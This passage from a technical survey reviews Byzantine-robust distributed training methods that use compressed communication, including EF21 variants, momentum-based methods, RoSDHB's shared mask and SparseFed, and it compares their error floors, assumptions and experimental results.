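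Suppose a worker's gradient stays at (7, −5, 4, −3, 1), the server's version starts at zero, and C is Top-2. The worker sends 7 and −5 in the first round, 4 and −3 in the second, and 1 in the third. The squared error falls from 100 to 26, then to 1, then to 0. A worker that applied Top-2 directly to the gradient would send 7 and −5 every time, and the error would stay at 26. No damping is necessary, because a contractive compressor always brings the server's version closer to the gradient.

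This is a newer form of error feedback, known as EF21 after the method that introduced it. In the older form, the remainder that workers carry forward can stay large throughout training. In EF21, the gap tends to zero as the model converges. Rammal and colleagues describe their methods as the first provably Byzantine-robust methods with error feedback. Ghosh and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for the older form, but it assumed bounded gradients and the same data distribution for all workers, neither of which Byz-EF21 requires.

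Its floor is (4κ + 2√κ)ζ². With few attackers, κ is small and √κ is much larger than κ, so the floor is of a higher order than the lower bound. For a trimmed mean with one attacker among 1,000 workers, the floor is more than seven times what it would be without the square-root term.

This term also depends on a parameter in the proof, which sets the relative weight of the robust rule's error and the compressor's error. Rammal and colleagues chose the value that allows the largest learning rate. Setting it to 1 instead gives a floor of 8κζ², which is lower whenever κ is below 1/4, and reduces the largest permitted learning rate by a factor of at most √2. Biased compression therefore does not seem to require a worse floor.

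The number of rounds in the bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ. When Top-k keeps a tenth of the coordinates, ρ may be as low as 0.1, although it is higher when a few coordinates dominate the gradient. With B = 1, the theorem covers up to about 6% attackers.

### Compression in both directions

In the methods so far, the server sends every worker a full-length vector in each round. Byz-EF21-BC, a variant of Byz-EF21, also compresses these vectors. The server and the workers each keep a copy of a vector w, the workers' version of the model. After updating the true parameters θ, the server sends the compressed gap C(θ − w), which the server and the workers add to w. The workers then compute their gradients at w and send them as in Byz-EF21.

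The server is honest, so its replies need no defence against attackers. Compressing them leaves the error floor unchanged but slows training, because the bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the parameters of the two compressors. If both are 0.1, this factor is 100, compared with 10 for one compressor. Sign voting had already compressed both directions, but with unequal data it has an error floor even without attackers.

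### The extra smoothness assumption

All the methods from Byz-VR-MARINA onwards depend on changes in the gradient being small when the model moves a short distance. Many analyses of distributed training need this only for the average loss. Here the theorems also require that

- the honest workers' changes differ from one another by at most a constant times the length of the step,
- the noise in a minibatch estimate of a change is at most another constant times the length of the step, divided by √b for a minibatch of b examples.

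The first condition holds whenever each worker's loss is smooth. The second holds if the loss on each example is smooth. Byz-EF21 uses no minibatches, so it does not need the second condition. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that the second condition is often more realistic than the usual assumption of a fixed limit on minibatch noise, which can fail even for sums of quadratic losses.

They also note that the assumption fails if every gradient computation adds fresh noise that does not depend on the model, because the noise in a change in the gradient then stays the same however short the step is. Noise added for privacy would behave like this. Networks with ReLU units do not strictly satisfy the assumption either, because they have kinks where the gradient jumps.

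The methods also require a fixed dataset, because a worker that receives a continuous stream of new examples cannot compute a full gradient. Even with a fixed dataset, computing the full gradient is slow for a large network, and Byz-EF21 does so in every round.

### How the newer methods performed

Rammal and colleagues compared their methods with the original Byz-VR-MARINA on two small classification tasks, with 68 and 300 features, using 16 workers, three of them Byzantine. The server again used the coordinate-wise median with bucketing. Workers used Rand-k to send a tenth of their coordinates, and each minibatch contained 1% of a worker's data. In one setting, every worker had the full dataset. In the other, the honest workers had consecutive parts of the unshuffled dataset, so their data could differ more.

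Under the same four attacks as in the a9a experiment, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster than the original and reached lower errors. Their advantage was greatest under sign and label flipping when the data were split. The ranking was the same under two additional attacks.

A separate test measured the error floor more directly. Twenty honest workers formed two groups of ten, with the losses ½‖x‖² + ⟨u, x⟩ and ½‖x‖² + ⟨v, x⟩, where u and v are fixed vectors with 100 coordinates. Eight attackers imitated the first group, so the server could not distinguish them from honest workers. The lower bound comes from this same situation. When x moves, every worker's gradient changes by the same amount, so any difference between the honest workers' compressed changes is compression noise. Each worker sent 5 of the 100 coordinates. Byz-DASHA-PAGE settled closer to the optimum than Byz-VR-MARINA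 and fluctuated less over 15 runs.

This seems to conflict with the argument that the factor 1/r comes only from the proof, but the learning rates were ten times the theoretical ones. At such rates, the robust rule's errors on compressed changes can build up in R between full-gradient rounds, even if smaller steps would give a low floor. Separate estimates have an advantage in either case.

When workers sent a single coordinate per round and used full gradients, Byz-EF21 was faster than the original Byz-VR-MARINA until both stalled. It did better than the two newer unbiased methods on the smaller task under three attacks, including inner product manipulation, but Byz-DASHA-PAGE did noticeably better on the larger task under every attack.

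All these tasks used logistic regression with at most 300 parameters, so they show little about neural networks. The theory for the server's rule is also weak, because the proven value of c for the coordinate-wise median with bucketing grows in proportion to the number of parameters, although Allouah and colleagues' bound on κ for the plain median does not.

### The error floors compared

The table gives each guarantee's floor on the squared gradient. The example column uses 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, a trimmed mean with κ = 0.35, and a tenth of the coordinates sent. Where r applies, it is 0.1. BROADCAST's floor is on squared distance, so it is multiplied by L² to convert it.

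In this example, the floors of Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and Byz-DASHA-PAGE are within about 10% of the uncompressed floor. All three floors are about 100 times the lower bound of ζ²f/(4(n−2f)), although they have the same order in φ as the bound. A factor of about 6 in this gap comes from using the trimmed mean's κ instead of the best possible κ, and a factor of 16 comes from the constants in the two proofs, so compression contributes almost nothing.

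| Method | Compressor | Full gradients | Error floor | Example | Does compression raise the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed training | none | every round | 4κζ² | 1.4ζ² | – |
| BROADCAST | unbiased, almost exact | none after the start | 8.2(1+6ω)C²(L/μ)²ζ² | no guarantee | by less than 3% where the theorem applies |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | unbiased | sent uncompressed with probability r | 12κζ²/r | 42ζ² | yes, in the published bound |
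| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 | unbiased | sent uncompressed with probability r | 4κζ² + 2ζ²√(κ/(n−f)) | 1.5ζ² | no |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | unbiased | computed with probability r, sent compressed | 4κζ² + 2ζ²√(κ/(n−f)) | 1.5ζ² | no |
| Byz-EF21, one-way or two-way | contractive | computed every round, sent compressed | (4κ + 2√κ)ζ² | 2.6ζ² | no |
| Lower bound for any method | any | – | ζ²f/(4(n−2f)) | 0.014ζ² | – |

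## 2024–2026: momentum, biased compressors and a shared mask

Byz-VR-MARINA and most of its successors rely on full gradients to control minibatch noise. Momentum methods need only one small minibatch per round, because momentum averages the noise over many rounds. Researchers have combined momentum with compression in two ways. In one, each worker applies momentum to its gradient and then compresses the result. In the other, all workers send the same randomly chosen coordinates of their raw gradients, and the server applies momentum after decompression.

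### Momentum before compression

In Byz-EF21, workers send compressed corrections to a stored copy of their gradient, but they compute the full gradient in every round. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, replaced the full gradient with momentum. A round of their method, Byz-EF21-SGDM, has four steps:

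1. Worker i draws a minibatch and updates its momentum, vᵢ ← (1−η)vᵢ + η·(minibatch gradient). Here η = 1−β is the weight of the newest gradient.
2. It sends the compressed gap cᵢ = C(vᵢ − gᵢ), where gᵢ is the server's stored version of vᵢ and C is any contractive compressor, such as Top-k.
3. The worker and the server both update gᵢ ← gᵢ + cᵢ.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the n stored vectors and moves the model.

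Workers send an uncompressed gradient only once, at the start, and even that one comes from a minibatch.

Momentum helps the compressor as well as the robust rule. Suppose a worker's true gradient stays fixed and its minibatch noise has variance σ². If the worker tracked its raw minibatch gradient, that gradient would change each round by an expected squared distance of 2σ². With η = 0.1, the momentum vector changes by only 0.0105σ², 190 times less, so the stored version can stay close to it. The noise in the momentum vector has variance σ²/19, so honest workers' vectors also differ less when the robust rule combines them.

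After the model moves, however, vᵢ still contains gradients from earlier models, and they persist longer when η is smaller. The learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion to η.

### The ε⁻⁴ rate and the error floor

Liu and colleagues assume smooth losses, minibatch noise of variance at most σ² and data disagreement of at most ζ². They do not need convexity or bounded gradients. After T rounds with a small enough learning rate γ, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round is at most

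Γ₀/(γT) + [3η/(n−f) + 18κη + 6(1+6κ)η²/ρ + 24(1+6κ)η³/ρ²]·σ² + 18κζ²,

where Γ₀ combines the excess loss at the start with the initial error of the momentum vectors.

The compressor's ρ is always multiplied by η² or η³, so its effect shrinks faster than the other noise terms as η decreases. With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the best possible κ and ρ = 0.1, compression accounts for 97% of the bracket at η = 0.1, 52% at η = 0.01 and 7% at η = 0.001. The attackers' term, 18κη, does not shrink as quickly, and in the same example it is about 32 times 3η/(n−f), the only term that shrinks as honest workers join.

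If η is proportional to 1/√T, every term except the last falls at least as fast as 1/√T. Reducing the gradient's length to ε then takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. Ordinary minibatch training has the same rate, which is the best possible under standard assumptions. Methods that use full gradients in every round need on the order of ε⁻² rounds, but each round processes the whole dataset.

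The last term, 18κζ², is the error floor. Liu and colleagues describe it as smaller than the floor of any earlier method, and it has the same order as the lower bound when the rule's κ is of order f/n. With constants included, however, it is smaller than Byz-EF21's floor of (4κ + 2√κ)ζ² only if κ is below 1/49, which requires fewer than 2% attackers even with the best possible rule. For a trimmed mean with κ = 0.35, the floor is 6.3ζ² for Byz-EF21-SGDM, 2.6ζ² for Byz-EF21 and 1.5ζ² for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

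The factor of 18 probably overstates the real floor. The proof twice splits a squared sum into separate squares, which introduces factors of 3 and 6. Near the end of training, most of the separated terms are close to zero, so a more careful split should give a much smaller factor.

### A second round of smoothing

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, presented two successors at the machine-learning conference AISTATS. The first, Byz-DM21, smooths the momentum again:

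uᵢ ← (1−η)uᵢ + ηvᵢ.

The worker then compresses uᵢ − gᵢ instead of vᵢ − gᵢ. Everything else stays the same.

Li and colleagues prove that for small η the second smoothing roughly halves the noise variance. At η = 0.1, it falls from σ²/19 to σ²/38. This alone is a weak argument for the method, because a single momentum with η = 0.05 has almost the same variance and delay.

The target also moves more smoothly, which is the more useful change. The newest minibatch enters uᵢ with weight η² = 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the expected squared jump per round falls from 0.0105σ² to 0.0003σ². Setting η to 0.05 with single momentum would reduce the jump only to 0.0026σ². The compressor therefore tracks a less noisy target, and the term with η²/ρ in the earlier bound becomes one with η⁴/ρ.

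The number of rounds is still of order ε⁻⁴, and the published constants are worse than for single momentum. The floor is 32κζ², and the bound also has a noise term of 28ησ² that depends on neither κ nor the number of workers. Li and colleagues write that without attackers, training speeds up as workers join, but the theorem does not show this because of the noise term. The bound for Byz-EF21-SGDM has no such term, so only experiments support double momentum at high accuracy.

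### Correcting the delay

The second successor, Byz-VR-DM21, removes most of the delay. Each worker computes the gradient of the same new minibatch at both the new and the old parameters. If these two gradients are a and b, the first momentum update becomes

vᵢ ← a + (1−η)(vᵢ − b).

Suppose the true gradient in one coordinate falls from 4 to 3, vᵢ is exactly 4 and η is 0.1. The new minibatch overestimates the gradient by 5 at both points, so b = 9 and a = 8. Ordinary momentum gives 0.9·4 + 0.1·8 = 4.4, an error of 1.4, of which 0.9 comes from the delay and 0.5 from the noise. The corrected update gives 8 + 0.9·(4 − 9) = 3.5, an error of 0.5 that comes only from the noise.

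Byz-VR-MARINA also evaluates each minibatch at two points, but its errors build up until a full gradient clears them. Here the factor 1−η shrinks old errors, so workers never need to compute a full gradient.

With the delay corrected, the learning rate has to shrink only in proportion to √η, and the number of rounds falls to order ε⁻³. Making the gradient ten times shorter then takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000. However, each round takes two gradient computations, and the loss on every example must be smooth, which Byz-DM21 does not require. The floor is again 32κζ². Li and colleagues state both rates only for ε² of at least 64κζ², so when the workers' data differ, the faster rate gets training to the floor sooner but not below it.

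### Tests with 40% and 45% attackers

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a9a with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and unequal data. Every method sent a tenth of the coordinates. The server combined neighbour averaging with either the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median. Under sign-flipping, label-flipping, inner product manipulation and "a little is enough" attacks, the new methods, Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21, outperformed Byz-EF21-SGDM, Byz-VR-MARINA and BROADCAST without SAGA. Byz-VR-DM21 was faster than Byz-DM21. Byz-VR-MARINA could also converge quickly, but its loss fluctuated strongly under attack.

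They also measured the variance of the honest messages during these runs. It was low for Byz-VR-DM21 and stayed low after convergence. Byz-DM21 reached about the same level as Byz-VR-MARINA without computing any full gradients. This supports the explanation that the methods withstand attacks by making honest workers' messages similar.

The comparison is less clear because the methods used different compressors. Each used one that its theory covers, which was Top-k for the momentum methods and Rand-k for the others, so only the comparison with Byz-EF21-SGDM isolates the effect of the second smoothing. The theorems also guarantee little with this many attackers. With 8 attackers among 20 workers, κ is at least 2, so the proven error floor is at least 64ζ², while the lower bound for any method is 0.5ζ².

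Liu and colleagues had tested Byz-EF21-SGDM with 9 Byzantine workers among 20. On a9a, with minibatches of one example and a single coordinate per message, it converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA in every scenario. They also trained a small convolutional network on 5% of FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes, sending a tenth of the coordinates. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

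| Rule, with neighbour averaging | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | Inner product manipulation | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 80.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 70.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.3 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 74.7 | 70.3 |

Losing only 2 to 10 percentage points with 45% attackers is a strong result, but Liu and colleagues split the data evenly between workers, and some of the attacks were weaker than their names suggest. For inner product manipulation, the attackers sent −0.1 times the mean of the honest corrections rather than of the honest gradients. The server adds each worker's corrections to a stored vector, so if an attacker starts from an honest gradient and the honest gradients then shrink to zero, its stored vector ends up near 1.1 times that first gradient, regardless of which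 direction would do the most harm later. A better attack would choose corrections that move the stored vector to a harmful target and keep it there.

### Clipping as a compressor

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky et al., March 2026) extended this design to protect the workers' data with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can change the probability that a worker sends any given message. Each worker clips its message, shortening it to a fixed length τ if it is longer, and then adds random noise.

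Islamov and colleagues' method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, treats clipping as the compressor. Each worker clips the gap between its momentum and its stored vector, adds the privacy noise and sends the result. Clipping is contractive, but its ρ depends on the input. Clipping a vector of length 10 to length 1 leaves a squared error of 81 out of 100, so ρ is 0.19, while for a vector of length 100, ρ is only 0.02. They prove, without the usual assumption that gradients are bounded, that the gaps stay bounded with high probability, which keeps ρ away from zero. A second momentum, on the server, stops the noise from building up in the stored vectors.

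Clipping saves no bandwidth, since each message still has d coordinates. The result matters for compression because it shows what happens when fresh noise never fades. Leaving out constants, the bound on the squared gradient depends on the sum of three terms,

√d/(ε₀√(n−f)) + √κ·√d/ε₀ + √κ,

where ε₀ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The first term is the cost of privacy and the last is the cost of attackers. The middle term is an extra penalty for providing privacy and tolerating attackers at the same time. Unlike the first term, it doesn't shrink as more workers join if the attackers' share stays the same. With 95 honest workers, 5 attackers and the best possible κ, it is 2.3 times the first term. With ten times as many of each, it is 7.3 times the first term.

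Islamov and colleagues compared the method with two other private methods on MNIST, using 20 honest workers and varying numbers of attackers. The method was at least as accurate as the other two in all the settings shown.

The second design relies on compression noise not having to differ between workers, unlike privacy noise, which anyone who knew it could subtract.

### One mask for all workers

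Gupta and colleagues proposed RoSDHB, which also appeared at AISTATS in 2026. A round has five steps:

1. The server draws k of the d coordinates at random and broadcasts this mask with the current model.
2. Each worker computes its gradient and sends its values in those k coordinates.
3. The server multiplies the values by d/k and fills in zeros elsewhere.
4. It updates a separate momentum vector for each worker with the result.
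5. It applies a robust rule to the n momentum vectors and moves the model.

The compressor is still Rand-k, but all workers drop the same coordinates. With separate Rand-2 masks, two honest workers with the same gradient usually send different vectors. With a shared mask that keeps the first and third coordinates, two workers with the gradient (7, −5, 4, −3, 1) both send (17.5, 0, 10, 0, 0). If all the honest workers have this gradient, any aggregation rule with a finite κ returns exactly this vector, whatever the attackers send.

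When the gradients differ, let μ be the honest mean and V the variance around it. The effect of each kind of mask follows from two short calculations:

- With a shared mask, the difference between a worker's gradient and the mean survives in a coordinate with probability k/d, multiplied by d/k. Its expected square is (k/d)·(d/k)² = d/k times the original square, so the variance of the messages is (d/k)V.
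- With separate masks, the expected squared length of a message is d/k times that of its gradient, which gives (d/k)(‖μ‖² + V) on average over the workers. If there are many workers, the mean of the messages is close to μ. Subtracting ‖μ‖² leaves a variance of (d/k)V + (d/k−1)‖μ‖².

A shared mask therefore scales up existing disagreement, while separate masks also create new disagreement in proportion to the gradient. With ‖μ‖² = 100, V = 10 and d/k = 10, the variance is 100 with a shared mask and 1,000 with separate ones. For 4 attackers among 20 workers, the best possible rule may have a squared error of 33 with a shared mask and 333 with separate ones.

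A shared mask also fixes the failure of coordinate-wise rules on sparse messages. If 20 honest workers all have a gradient of 1 in some coordinate and d/k is 10, either all of them send the coordinate or none do. The trimmed mean returns 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1, the correct value. With separate masks, it almost always returns 0.

### What momentum does after decompression

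When workers share a mask, their compression errors no longer cancel. If 100 honest workers with the gradient above use separate Rand-2 masks, their average has an expected squared error of 1.5. With a shared mask, the error is 150, the same as for one worker. Separate masks would therefore be better if there were no attackers.

But attackers have no control over this common error, and it has mean zero, so momentum can average it out over time. It also removes most of the extra factor d/k from the disagreement. According to a lemma by Gupta and colleagues, if the honest variance is at most V in every round, the variance of the momentum vectors settles at no more than

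[β + (1−β)·d/k]·V.

At d/k = 10, the factor in brackets is 1.9 for β = 0.9 and 1.09 for β = 0.99. Gupta and colleagues also analysed a version in which workers choose their own masks, and found that the shared mask improved the convergence rate by an order of magnitude.

Top-k keeps the largest coordinates, which a random mask cannot guarantee. But with Top-k, workers would choose different coordinates, and an honest server could pick a common set only by relying on what workers report about their gradients.

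### RoSDHB's theorem

Gupta and colleagues allow data disagreement to grow with the gradient, up to ζ² + B²‖∇F‖². Their B² plays the role of B in the theorems for Byz-VR-MARINA and its successors. If κB² ≤ 1/7, the learning rate is at most k/(23,200·dL) and β = √(1 − 24γL), then the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round is at most

45(F₀−F*)/(γT(1−κB²)) + 216κζ²/(1−κB²).

At B = 1, the condition allows up to 11% attackers with the best possible rule. No method can tolerate an attacker share of 1/(2+B²) or more, which is one third at B = 1.

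With the largest permitted learning rate, the first term is proportional to (d/k)/(T(1−κB²)). When B = 0, compression affects only the convergence speed and attackers affect only the error floor. When B is positive, attackers also slow convergence, because they increase the factor 1/(1−κB²), which multiplies the compression factor d/k.

This factor never exceeds 7/6 in the formula, but the interaction in the proof is larger. In an earlier step, progress per round is proportional to roughly 1/2 − 3κB², which falls from 0.49 at B = 0 to 0.06 when κB² reaches its limit of 1/7. The proof then replaces this expression with 1/18 in all cases. In this analysis, more attackers could therefore slow compressed training by a factor of up to about eight.

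RoSDHB's theorem assumes smoothness only of the honest workers' average loss, whereas the one for Byz-DASHA-PAGE also limits how differently the workers' gradients may change. To show the difference, Gupta and colleagues construct two losses, Lx²/2 + x⁴/12 and Lx²/2 − x⁴/12. Their average is smooth, but their gradients change in increasingly different ways as x grows. The example does not quite work, because each gradient's squared distance from their mean is x⁶/9, which no choice of ζ and B can bound, so RoSDHB's theorem does not cover it either. Losses with gradients Lx + sin(x²) and Lx − sin(x²) would work, since these gradients never differ from their mean by more than 1.

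### Full gradients and minute steps

RoSDHB uses momentum in place of other methods of removing compression noise, but its theorem covers only full gradients. Gupta and colleagues leave minibatches to future work.

The constant 23,200 also makes the theorem uninformative for runs of realistic length. At the start, the squared gradient norm of a smooth loss is at most 2L(F₀−F*). The first term of the bound falls below that value only after about 522,000·d/k rounds, or 5.2 million if workers send a tenth of their coordinates. The corresponding β is about 0.99995, which averages over roughly 19,000 rounds.

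Gupta and colleagues describe RoSDHB's guarantee as matching that of Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which is true only if constants are ignored. With 95 honest workers, 5 attackers, the best possible aggregation rule, d/k = 10 and B = 0, the part of the bound that shrinks as T grows is about 10 million times L(F₀−F*)/T for RoSDHB. For Byz-DASHA-PAGE with full gradients, in the case most favourable to it, the factor is about 44. Gupta and colleagues point out that compression harms Byz-DASHA-PAGE less when there are many workers and few attackers. This is because its workers use separate masks, whose errors partly cancel.

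The floors below are for B = 0, and the example again uses κ = 0.35.

| Method | Compressor | Gradients in each round | Rounds to reach ε | Floor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | contractive | one minibatch | order ε⁻⁴ | 18κζ² | 6.3ζ² |
| Byz-DM21 | contractive | one minibatch | order ε⁻⁴ | 32κζ² | 11ζ² |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | contractive | one minibatch, at two points | order ε⁻³ | 32κζ² | 11ζ² |
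| RoSDHB | Rand-k, shared mask | full | order ε⁻² | 216κζ² | 76ζ² |

### RoSDHB in experiments

In practice, RoSDHB worked with much larger steps than its theorem allows. Gupta and colleagues used learning rates between 0.16 and 0.7. At k/d = 0.1, the theorem would allow a rate of 0.16 only if L were below 0.00003, which would make the loss almost linear.

The experiments used a 12,000-parameter network trained on MNIST for 250 rounds with full gradients, and the 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 rounds with minibatches of 128. Ten honest workers held moderately unequal data, and one or more attackers joined them. The server used the trimmed mean. The attackers used inner product manipulation or "a little is enough". Against RoSDHB, they chose the attack strength that moved the server's result furthest from the honest workers' mean.

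Under inner product manipulation, RoSDHB reached over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On MNIST, when workers sent at most a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. The ranking was the same under the "a little is enough" attack. The next table gives the rounds each method needed to reach 85% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, and the number of coordinates each worker sent, averaged over five runs.

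| Dataset | k/d | Attackers | Rounds, RoSDHB | Rounds, Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Coordinates, RoSDHB | Coordinates, Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1 | 81 | 161 | 48,000 | 95,000 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1 | 21 | 117 | 24,000 | 138,000 |
| MNIST | 1 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 125,000 | 232,000 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 3 | 134 | 193 | 79,000 | 114,000 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3 | 33 | 185 | 40,000 | 219,000 |
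| MNIST | 1 | 3 | 18 | 35 | 215,000 | 412,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1 | 25 | 127 | 70 million | 383 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 1 | 28 | 150 | 238 million | 1,268 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 3 | 87 | 152 | 243 million | 456 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 3 | 68 | 246 | 567 million | 2,079 million |

Stronger compression did not always save bandwidth. On MNIST, RoSDHB sent the fewest coordinates in total at k/d = 0.1. Halving the message size from there roughly quadrupled the number of rounds.

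The table also shows that the effects of compression and attackers multiply. On MNIST, going from one attacker to three increased the number of rounds by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.75 at every compression level, so the extra attackers added many more rounds to the strongly compressed runs. On CIFAR-10, the factor rose with compression, from 2.4 at k/d = 0.75 to 3.4 at k/d = 0.25.

The gap of 26 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is mostly a difference in speed. Ten workers with minibatches of 128 process 384,000 images in 300 rounds, which is fewer than eight passes through the training data and too few for either network to reach its final accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tuned the learning rates without attackers and chose 0.7 for RoSDHB and 0.03 for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The results suggest that a shared mask allows much larger steps, but they don't show that it lowers the error floor. With only ten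 honest workers, the errors from separate masks cancel little, which also favours RoSDHB.

Unequal data widened the gap in a harder MNIST test, where RoSDHB reached 93.7% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached 71.9% with one attacker and a tenth of the coordinates sent. Gupta and colleagues did not compare RoSDHB with Byz-EF21-SGDM or its successors, so it is still unknown which of the two momentum designs is better.

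### Attackers who know the mask

Every worker receives the mask before it sends anything, so attackers know which coordinates count in the current round. The proof's bound already covers attackers with this knowledge. The server fixes the model before it draws the mask, so the attackers' earlier messages cannot depend on the draw. After the server sends the mask, the robust rule's guarantee holds for any values the attackers send, and its error depends only on how much the honest workers' momentum vectors differ.

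The shared mask also stops attackers from choosing which coordinates they send. With separate masks they can choose, and the server cannot tell whether they did so at random. In the tests of Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the attackers drew their masks at random, so this older method lost to RoSDHB even though it faced weaker attackers than it might meet in practice.

The proof would fail if attackers knew future masks. This could happen if the server saved bandwidth by giving all workers a random seed at the start, from which they could compute every mask. Attackers could then steer the model towards points where the next mask distorts the gradient, and the compressed gradient would no longer be an unbiased estimate at those points. With a small learning rate, attackers could move the model only slightly between rounds, so they might gain little, but no theorem limits the damage. RoSDHB avoids the problem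 by drawing a new mask in each round, after the previous round's messages have arrived.

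## 2021–2026: coarse or sparse updates as a limit on attackers

Compression noise can hide attackers, but compression also reduces the number of different messages each worker can send. Several defences use this second effect by restricting what workers may send, what the server applies to the model, or both. Later attacks have shown that these restrictions stop some kinds of sabotage much better than others.

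### What a format check can catch

A server that expects k coordinates can reject a message with more than k values, a repeated coordinate or an infinite value. If the server chose the coordinates, as with a shared mask, it can also reject values for any other coordinate.

However, such checks do not limit the values. The server also cannot tell whether a Top-k message contains the worker's largest coordinates, because it never receives the others.

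Unless the server chooses the coordinates, attackers can all send the same ones. Suppose 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, each send 1% of their coordinates. On average, about one honest worker sends any given coordinate. If all five attackers send it, they outnumber the honest senders more than 99% of the time. The format limits these attackers to 1% of the coordinates in each round, but they are usually the majority of workers sending those coordinates.

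The server can add a limit on the norm of each message, which stops huge values. If encryption hides individual messages from the server, each worker would have to prove cryptographically that its message is within the limit.

### SparseFed: applying only the largest coordinates

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, combined a length limit with sparsification on the server. They were mainly concerned with targeted attacks, which make a model mislabel certain examples while it stays accurate on the rest. A round has four steps:

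1. A random group of workers compute updates on their own data.
2. Workers shorten any update longer than L to length L, and the server enforces this limit.
3. The server averages the updates, applies momentum and adds the result to a memory vector.
4. It applies only the k largest coordinates of the memory to the model, then sets them to zero in the memory.

Here the attackers cannot choose the coordinates, because the server selects them after averaging. The length limit forces an attacker to choose between small changes to many parameters and larger changes to a few. With 100 workers in a round and L = 5, one attacker can move the average by a distance of at most 0.05. If it spreads this over all 6.6 million parameters of the network in the main experiments, each changes by about 0.00002, which is unlikely to put any of them among the k largest. If it concentrates on 1,000 parameters,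 each changes by about 0.0016, but the attacker has to achieve its goal with only those 1,000. If an attacker participates only once, much of its contribution may still be in the memory when training ends.

Both the length limit and sparsification are necessary. With the length limit alone, colluding attackers got the model to mislabel all their chosen images. Sparsification alone also failed completely, because attackers could enlarge their updates until they controlled the k largest coordinates.

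SparseFed doesn't reduce uploads, since the server needs the full updates to find the largest coordinates of their average. Panda and colleagues therefore tested a version based on FetchSGD, in which workers send a short summary (a sketch) from which the server can approximately recover those coordinates. This cut communication by a factor of 10 and also limited the attack. But in the published algorithm, each worker clips the length of its own gradient before making the sketch, and an attacker could skip the clipping unless the server checked the sketch's length.

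### The certified radius

SparseFed comes with a certified radius, an upper limit on how far attackers can move the final model. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters of the attacked model and those of a model trained without the attack. According to the theorem, it is at most

Λ(1 + wc)^Λ · (a + 2e), with w = min(d, 2k).

Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, a is the most that attackers can change the average update in a round, and e is the most that sparsification can change it. The constant c limits how strongly a difference between two models affects any one gradient coordinate. Without sparsification, w equals d and e is zero.

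The formula reflects how errors spread. A small change to the model in one round alters the honest gradients in the next, which changes the model further. If the attacked and unattacked runs each update only k coordinates per round, this process can add error to at most 2k coordinates per round instead of all d.

At realistic sizes the limit is far too large to be useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Λ was about 240. Panda and colleagues derived c = 1/4 for a single-layer network. With that value and k = 1,000, the factor (1 + wc)^Λ is about 10^648. Without sparsification it would be about 10^1,492.

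The formula's limit can also be too small when learning rates are below 1, as they were in these experiments. Suppose a model has one parameter and its gradient is −10 times that parameter, so c = 10. Training runs for ten rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, and an attacker shifts every gradient by 1. The gap between the runs with and without the attack doubles every round and grows by a further 0.1, so it reaches 102, but the formula's limit is only 11. Panda and colleagues also provide a round-by-round calculation that avoids this error, but for the CIFAR-10 runs its result is even larger than the formula's, so the case for SparseFed depends on its experiments.

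### SparseFed under attack

In the main tests on three of the four image datasets, 100 workers took part in each round, and about two of them were attackers. Each worker held images from only one class. The attackers sent identical updates designed to make the model mislabel 500 images. On FEMNIST, about one worker in 35 was an attacker, and the attackers tried to make the model classify handwritten 7s as 1s. The table shows the percentage of targeted images on which the attack succeeded. All the defences included the length limit. Bulyan is a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean.

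| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 81 | 100 | no convergence |
| Bulyan | 36 | 82 | 100 | no convergence |
| SparseFed | 5 | 23 | 2 | 3 |

In another CIFAR-10 test, with 200 attackers among 10,000 workers, the attack success rate was 26% against SparseFed and over 90% against the other three defences. The size of SparseFed's advantage varies between tests.

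SparseFed also lowers accuracy when there are no attackers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90% with no defence, 88% with the length limit alone, 80% with SparseFed at k = 1,000, and 87% with SparseFed at k = 50,000. The larger k still gave useful protection. In a test with 100 attackers among 10,000 workers, attackers who kept the loss of overall accuracy to about five percentage points succeeded on roughly 5% of their targets, compared with half under the length limit alone.

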